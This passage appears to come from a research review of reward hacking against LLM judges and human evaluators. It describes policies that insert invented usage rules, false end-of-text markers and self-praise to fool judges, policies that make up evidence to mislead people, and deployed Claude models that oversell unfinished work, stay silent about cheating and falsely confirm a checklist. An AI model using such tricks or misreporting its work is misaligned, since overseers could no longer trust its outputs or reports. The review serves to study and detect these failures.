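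### What 12 pairings can't settle

Wang had only two policies. For each policy, the gap is the judge's log-odds minus a fixed number, so the gap and the judge's skill rise and fall together, and only the difference between the policies can distinguish them as predictors. The interval for the difference between skill's and the gap's correlations with the later fooled fraction reaches zero, so the data can't formally show that skill predicts that fraction better than the gap does. The pairings also share judges and policies, and each had only two to four runs.

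An attempt to find a better predictor was inconclusive. Wang chose a statistic using eight pairings, then used it to rank three new judges before looking at their results. The statistic put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. AUC got all three right, but a random ranking would do that one time in six.

Kenton and colleagues, as quoted by Wang, hold that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their judge was weaker than the policy for most of the run, and weakening it further made the hacking start sooner. Since the policy's training was otherwise the same, this change lowered both the judge's skill and its skill relative to the policy, so either could explain the earlier hacking.

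Wang's experiments barely test Kenton's case. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it judged, and it solved nearly as many of the problems (58.5%, against the policy's 61%). The policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.98 against this judge, but it also reached 0.97 against a judge of its own size, which left almost no room for a worse result. The smaller judge also came from a different model family.

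Both sets of results show that weak judges are risky. Wang's also show that a judge's large lead over the policy is not enough protection. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was about 15 times the size of the smaller policy, but its false-positive rate still rose from 16% to 47%. Measuring a judge's skill before training also has limits. Wang applies the AUC finding only to general-purpose models used as judges without further training, because Huang and colleagues' specially trained judge was more accurate and still failed.

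### Judges of long transcripts

Wang's policies could write at most 256 tokens per answer. An agent's transcript may be thousands of times longer, and the one mistake that matters can be anywhere in it. *OSReward* found that judges' errors rose sharply on longer attempts, but its judges saw only the last five screenshots, while other studies gave judges the whole record.

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 transcripts of agents that used tools to search the web, handle files or deal with customers. People labelled each of the agents' 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 language models then labelled the same steps. On the longest quarter of the transcripts, the models' accuracy per step fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and their success rate at finding the first harmful step fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

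Length may not be the only cause, since the longer transcripts often came from harder tasks. A long transcript also has more places where the first error could be, so an exact match is less likely. The two models whose errors Fan and colleagues examined most closely both tended to label steps as helpful when they weren't, so a policy trained on such labels would earn reward for neutral and harmful steps.

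The recordings in *AgentHorizon*, a benchmark by Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), are much longer, with a median of 121 steps. People carried out pairs of similar computer tasks, and the researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, which produced recordings of competent work that did not do what the instruction asked. In one, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon and then coloured and exported it as requested, so only someone who checked the shape would notice the mismatch.

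The table shows how several judges did on the harder part of this benchmark. Some judges used tools to look through each recording, and others received all of it at once. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful recordings and its accuracy on failed ones.

| Judge | How it read the recording | Balanced accuracy | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
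| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 80.9% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 77.7% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 77.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.0% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 68.6% | 19.3% | 43.6% |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen accepted nearly four times as many failures, so a policy trained against Qwen would have many more mistakes to exploit. Tools for searching the record helped GPT-5.5 but made Qwen worse, so they do not reliably improve a judge.

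Length alone can't explain these errors. Lù and colleagues put a recording in the harder part if three other models often misjudged it. The two parts had similar median lengths (122 steps in the harder part and 118 in the easier one), but GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 80.9% on the harder part and 92.6% on the easier one. The judges had particular trouble with unwanted side effects, such as a message posted to an entire company when the user had asked for something narrower. Even GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24% of the recordings with such effects, compared with 78% of those in which the main goal was not met. The recordings show near misses by people, so the error rates may not apply to agents, which also crash, get stuck in loops and stray from the task.

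A judge may also seem to detect faults that don't show in the text it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, put faults into the records of a simulated support desk without changing the final reply. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because their text was identical. When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The faults were simple and artificial, so this result may not carry over to messier work. Even there, a judge that reads only the final reply can't detect faults that the reply conceals, so a policy rewarded by such a judge has no reason to avoid them.

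None of these studies trained a policy against its judge, so their error rates may not hold for a policy trained that way. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's errors depend on the transcripts it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may be wrong for another. The first item in the paper's future work is a test of transcript length, specified in advance.

### Work without agreed criteria

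A long transcript can still have a clear standard of success, such as whether the logo contains a triangle. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider work that lacks such a standard. They examine the plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe.

A task is crisp if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few could write down the rule they use. The worrying tasks are those "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of experiments on today's models implies about a more capable one.

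Bowkis and colleagues' main argument about training is that it selects for errors reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's research reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 90 and miss 10. Training on the reviewers' approval discourages the 90. If it succeeds completely, the reports contain far fewer errors, but reviewers miss all of them. If some of the 10 make a report more impressive, training also makes those errors more common. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be optimised for it more strongly.

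They give other reasons to expect mistakes that are hard to catch. An agent may make errors that no person would, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read. Even correct papers can mislead when someone combines them. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is safe, but if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

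The argument is about human reviewers, but its selection step also applies to an LLM judge. A judge that learned its standards from human ratings may share the raters' blind spots, and if it learned them another way, training will still select for whatever errors it misses.

There is little direct evidence for this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations using impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. These figures show that models cheat and lie when they can't do the work, but not that training against a judge caused it. Impossible coding tasks are also judged by an unusually clear criterion, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch.

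One reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to fuzzy ones, since models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues answer that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because readers can give reliable feedback on it. If no one can judge the results of a fuzzy task, no one can confirm that the skill has carried over to it.

Another reply is that science has always made mistakes and corrected them later. The researchers accept this for most fields, including physics, where experiments eventually expose a wrong theory. But they worry that a wrong conclusion about an AI system's safety could lead to its release before anyone finds the error. This concern has less force for a policy trained to write software or business reports, because later failures would often reveal what the judge had missed. Even then, the correction might come long after training had rewarded the mistake.

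Splitting a fuzzy task into smaller questions could help if each question is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the smaller questions will also be fuzzy, and someone still has to combine answers that may share the same errors. They suggest testing such methods on tasks that an expert can judge reliably but a non-expert can't, using the expert's verdict in place of the hidden answer key used in mathematics.

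## Training runs on open-ended tasks

Essays, medical advice and general requests have no answer key, so researchers who train policies on them need a substitute. Some use a single stronger judge that isn't used in training. Others use a panel of strong judges, or build a known flaw into the training judge and check whether the policy exploits it.

Each substitute can mislead. A stronger judge may share the training judge's weaknesses, the members of a panel may all make the same mistake, and a planted flaw provides no evidence about other flaws. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades every checkpoint with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, but does not interpret the size of the gap between their scores. Changes in the scores during training are more informative. A stronger judge that always marks two points too high makes the same error at every checkpoint, so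 that error can't make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. But an error that the policy learns to trigger grows during training and can raise the stronger judge's scores too.

### A policy that fooled the stronger judge

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as their "gold-standard" judge, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large preference model. They had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 separate requests.

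Most policies trained against the judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but every policy ended up exploiting its judge. The researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the collapse happened each time.

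From the scores alone, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies again earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but now their scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

The outputs showed that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had instead learned the self-praising refusals described earlier. When a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it claimed that platform rules forbade essays. It then marked the end of its response and added praise for the refusal and a list of invented rules banning exactly this request. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the rules as real, noted "no adversarial content" and gave the reply a 9. Its instructions had told it to look for text written to win a high score and to treat any such output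 as very poor. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success. The policy used the same strategy consistently in the 100 outputs they read.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The table gives win rates against the baseline, adjusted for style. Both trained policies started as Llama-3.1-8B, and one was trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers.

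| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Policy trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

Without the style adjustment, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of the hard-prompt comparisons. It had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and favour the policy's answer. The policy also added false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised itself. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

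### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Tests before training would not have shown which judges would lead to a collapse. The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) with what later happened to the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies.

| Training judge | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b by the end |
|---|---|---|
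| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 0.851 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 0.860 | Collapsed |
| 4B, imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
| 8B, imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |

The two 4B judges differed by less than 0.01 in agreement but led to opposite outcomes, and the judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse. The length of the imitated reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse collapses than one that wrote about 200, and neither did as well as the judge in the last row, which wrote nearly 1,000.

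Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. That is true if the aim is a high score from the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. But a judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, and a trick that works on the copy will probably work on the original. If so, the imitating judges were no harder to fool, and their failures went unnoticed because gpt-oss-120b had the same ones. Copying can't fully explain the tricks' success, though, because they also fooled GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judges.

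### A panel of three judges

Mahmoud and colleagues instead used gpt-oss-120b as a training judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards from either gpt-oss-120b or the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in reward came from the judges. *MetaRubric* (2026), a later study of rubric rewards, also uses a panel of three stronger judges.

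The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to find the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three members reject criteria that make up 8 of that, the rate is 40%. A criterion isn't counted as exploited if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate is a cautious estimate, provided the panel is usually right.

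The table also shows scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so this check used neither the training judges nor the panel.

| | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
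| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score, medical run | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450, medical run | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose throughout, but the panel's reward levelled off and then fell. By step 450, the policy had lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The stronger judge prevented this increase in exploitation but still gave a substantial share of its new credit to criteria that the whole panel rejected.

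The judges' errors were mostly generous readings. The researchers had a language model classify 53,447 undeserved credits, and it found three kinds in similar numbers:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A criterion might require a recommendation and the reason for it, and the judge would accept the recommendation alone.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never said, because it seemed to follow from the context.
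- In 29%, the answer discussed the right topic but didn't make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b. The mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. Unlike Liu's policies, which found a new trick late in training, these policies earned increasing credit from the same kinds of mistake.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, and then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers without the rubric. For each answer, the measure is

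(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it) / number of tokens

averaged over all answers. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in front of it. Within each run, its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to stop. But it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

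### How much the panel's verdict is worth

The researchers checked the judges against medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 verdicts on individual criteria in each field. Their measure, macro-F1, combines performance on passed and failed criteria, with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about as well as the members of the panel used to check it.

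The experts' labels therefore support the claim that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge. They give much less reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when the two disagree, so some of the 15–28% of new credit counted as undeserved may have been deserved. The labelled answers also came from GPT-4 models rather than the trained policies, whose answers may be harder to grade.

The three judges' votes may also be less informative than they seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. By the formula given earlier, three judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, or about 1.7 with Kohli's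 figure of 0.39. Both studies used other tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide to Mahmoud's panel. Each member of that panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, which could come from accuracy or shared mistakes.

### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the rubrics themselves rewarded bad answers by having the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

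The table shows the average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, on the medical test questions and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical, before | Medical, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
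| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy's share of the weight for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the weight for avoiding things fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers contained more claims, and more false ones. These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric to test the cause.

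The instructions for rating without rubrics probably influenced the result. They told the judges to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one, and the first description fits the trained policy's answers well. The effect was also much smaller on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions where they reached a decision. All three judges still rated the trained policy's medical answers as less factually correct. The rubric score on HealthBench rose by nearly half while the overall rating fell slightly, so at least one of the two is a poor measure of quality.

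A better judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The overall rating of the medical answers fell by more than two points when GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward and by about one when gpt-oss-120b did. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### Planting a known bias

An experimenter who plants the flaw knows exactly what to look for. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL on this principle. One judge scores an answer against a rubric, from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

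rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B played both judges. The training questions came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The table lists all eight runs.

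| Training questions | Rewarded feature | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Set phrases such as "feel free" | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words such as "empower" | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part layout | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
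| VerInstruct | Warm closing remarks | Never | – |
| HealthBench | A fixed layout | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares a feature's odds of appearing in good answers with its odds of appearing in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Suppose self-praise appears in 20% of good answers and a third of bad ones. The odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. Features with a higher ratio generally took off sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, which makes those features more common before the bonus has much effect.

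There were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how often the policy writes the feature. The researchers think the last two features never increased sharply because they were rare in those settings. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure, because if the second judge reliably detects a feature, exposure depends mostly on how often the policy writes it.

Once exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded phrases rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part layout, however, took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference to that pace. The layout may have been hard for the policy to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.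 Raising the bonus's weight from 0.3 to 1.0 did make exploitation start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for the phrases on HealthBench and at step 262 instead of 316 for the layout.

The policies trained with a bonus also did worse at the task than a policy trained without one. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The policy rewarded for self-praise scored only 36.1, while those rewarded for warm closings and set phrases scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model. A benchmark with an LLM judge could miss such damage. When a policy was rewarded for self-praise on VerInstruct, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

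### Finding the exploit in the training logs

A developer doesn't know which biases a judge has, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the exploits from the training logs alone. The agent saw the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, and then searched the steps in between for where the change began.

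The best version of the agent found exploitation in all six runs where it had occurred. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error was 82 steps, for the three-part layout, which spread gradually. Checking a run cost about five cents. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected exploitation in every run but was less accurate about when it began. With Claude Haiku as its model, it estimated that one exploit started at step 158, when the actual start was step 460.

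A simpler monitor examined three answers from each of 16 steps, one step at a time, and missed three of the six exploits. Showing it the scores didn't help. A polite closing remark looks harmless in a single answer and is recognizable as an exploit only when it recurs across many answers.

Detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary training, because each of these runs had one planted bias and most biases left obvious traces in the wording or layout. The researchers tested the detectors only on runs with exploitation, so the results don't show how often they would raise false alarms. An agent that compares wording may also miss an answer that reads as well as before but contains more errors.

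### Three yardsticks compared

The table sets out what each yardstick can establish and how its users checked it against people.

| Yardstick | What it can establish | Check against people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stronger judge (Liu and colleagues) | Whether gains with the training judge carry over to a stronger one | The researchers read 100 outputs | The policy may fool both judges |
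| Panel of three (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Which credited criteria all three strong judges reject | Experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field | Shared errors, and no protection against a bad rubric |
| Planted bias (Wang and colleagues) | When the policy starts to exploit a known flaw | Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps | Natural biases may differ from planted ones |

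CHERRL gives the most reliable date for the start of exploitation, because the gap between the reward and the rubric score is the bonus. An average gap of 0.1 means that 20% of the answers earned the bonus, even if the rubric judge is wrong about their quality. But to measure whether quality fell, CHERRL relies on an LLM judge, as the other two studies do. That judge's scores differed from human scores by 0.095 on average, and it may also have biases that the policy exploited without anyone noticing.

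The panel is better suited to finding flaws that occur naturally, and it shows which criteria a training judge gets wrong. A single strong judge is the cheapest but gave the most misleading result, because Liu's policies learned to fool it. None of these experiments compared the evaluation methods on the same policy, so nobody knows whether the invented usage rules would have fooled Mahmoud's panel.

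### When a high score is evidence of quality

A high score is evidence of quality only if good answers are more likely to receive it than bad ones. In Zhou's arithmetic runs, training shrank that difference in likelihood even though the judges stayed the same. Training can also shrink it for a strong judge whose scores are used to measure quality.

For this reason, a developer can usually learn more from a fall in a strong judge's score than from a rise. When the training reward rises and the strong judge's score falls, as happened with Liu's non-reasoning judges, the policy has probably learned something that only the training judge rewards. When both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the judges share. Adding a second judge from another company gives only limited protection, since the tricks learned in Liu's experiments also worked on GPT-4.1, and in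 mathematics other judges often accepted the wrong answers that one judge had accepted.

One test that could distinguish improvement from deception is to remove any text that comments on the answer and have the judge score what remains. If the essay refusal no longer scored 9 without its invented rules and self-praise, those additions had earned it the score. This test would expose Liu's policies but do little to expose Mahmoud's, because their long answers contained no separate trick to remove.

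For those answers, a developer would have to check the content. Experts could check a random sample of factual claims from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them. If the policy had improved, the number of correct and useful claims should rise without a matching rise in false ones. The developer could also mix in questions that look open-ended but have a known answer hidden from the judge, such as a medical case with a confirmed diagnosis. If the judge's scores rose on these questions while the diagnoses got no better, the policy would be learning to exploit the judge.

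## Whether people are fooled too: a human study and reports on deployed models

An answer that fools an LLM judge may not fool a person. Developers who doubt a judge usually rely on people instead, so it matters whether a policy that learns to score well on an automated reward also learns to convince human readers.

### A study with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran what they present as the first test of whether models trained under ordinary conditions fool people too. They used PPO to train two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the correct answers. The human part of the study took 150 hours.

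The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the story, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a story of that length, so the evaluators had to skim it and rely on the argument. The programming problems came from APPS, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem, an average of 34 tests. Ten students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases.

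Two of the three rewards were preference models trained on human judgements. One learned from ratings of arguments about story questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a third preference model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward was verifiable and involved no judge, but a program could earn it while failing the harder tests.

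| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false positives (24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last row) can't come from a change in which questions the policy got wrong.

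In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, the figures in that row would mean that evaluators wrongly approved about 11 more answers in every hundred and wrongly rejected about five more correct ones. The trained arguments would then have made wrong answers more persuasive and also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

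Evaluators' comments showed how the policies misled them. The story policy invented evidence or picked out the parts of the story that suited its answer, and it made arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programming policy wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. Its code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

### Missing stories and the dispute over realism

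Other researchers later reran the published code and found two problems with the story task that the paper had not mentioned. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the policy could not have worked out the answer to most questions. The preference models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

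The policies in these reruns each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the released starting model chose B for 88.5% of the questions. When a policy can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

The critics then gave the policy and the Chatbot Arena preference model the full stories, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they kept the new model but again cut the stories short for the policy and hid them from the preference model, accuracy was much lower, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text greatly reduced accuracy, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original pattern.

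They did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this and similar faults explained most of the effect there.

The original team replied that they hid the story from the preference model deliberately, to simulate a reviewer who has no time to check a long source. They also said that training software commonly cuts long texts, especially outside the largest companies. The first point has some merit, since judges often lack the evidence they need. But the paper had contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments designed to produce misleading models, and it is not standard practice to train a policy to answer questions about a story it can't read.

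The criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements, because the evaluators had the stories and the trained policy's wrong answers fooled them more often. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size. It comes closer to showing what happens when a policy can't find the right answer and its grader can't tell whether an answer is right, which is also the situation on the hardest tasks that developers want to train on.

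How far the result extends to LLM judges depends on which weaknesses the policy exploits. A preference model trained on people's choices tends to share their blind spots, so arguments that exploit it have a good chance of working on people too. An off-the-shelf judge can have weaknesses that no person shares, such as accepting a lone "{" as an answer. People will easily spot outputs that exploit those weaknesses, but they may be fooled by a policy that learns to write tidy but wrong solutions.

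### An experienced user's account

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a long account of working with deployed models. It draws mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were recent Anthropic models at the time. It describes failures on long, hard-to-check work, which experiments that rely on an answer key can't cover, but it contains no controlled experiment.

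The models oversold their work, left out problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one task while waiting for another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model said it had kept the old code for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

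The same thing happened in other cases. In one, the model reported that the job was done even though a set-up script for some new machines had printed errors. In another, several copies of a model worked in parallel to raise a score, and one more copy merged their methods. One method was plainly cheating. The merging copy didn't point this out, but identified the cheating at once when Greenblatt asked.

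Greenblatt often had a separate copy of the model review the work, which used an LLM judge outside training. Reviewers described straightforward tasks reasonably well. On harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced them that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating involved. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's opinion could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress. Reviewers also seemed to judge worse when the system doing the project had used its own reviews along the way to decide what to work on. Greenblatt suspects that the system was in effect optimising against its reviewers, much as Wahi's agents did when one model rewrote their instructions.

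Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but reports a borderline case. To make an agent finish its work, Greenblatt's software let it stop only after it had written a sentence confirming that it had gone through a whole checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence without having gone through the checklist. Greenblatt calls this clearly a lie, and it also fits the earlier definition.

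These observations come from one person, who uses the models in an unusual way. Greenblatt runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects far fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Other users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task, but Greenblatt isn't sure how widely that rate applies.

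### Cheating on tests and overselling to readers

Broader surveys show that such behaviour isn't confined to one user, but most of them measure something else. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, reviews recent cases, most of which involve automated tests. The testing organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one programming benchmark. In an audit of another benchmark, the coding company Cursor judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution to 63% of the problems it solved.

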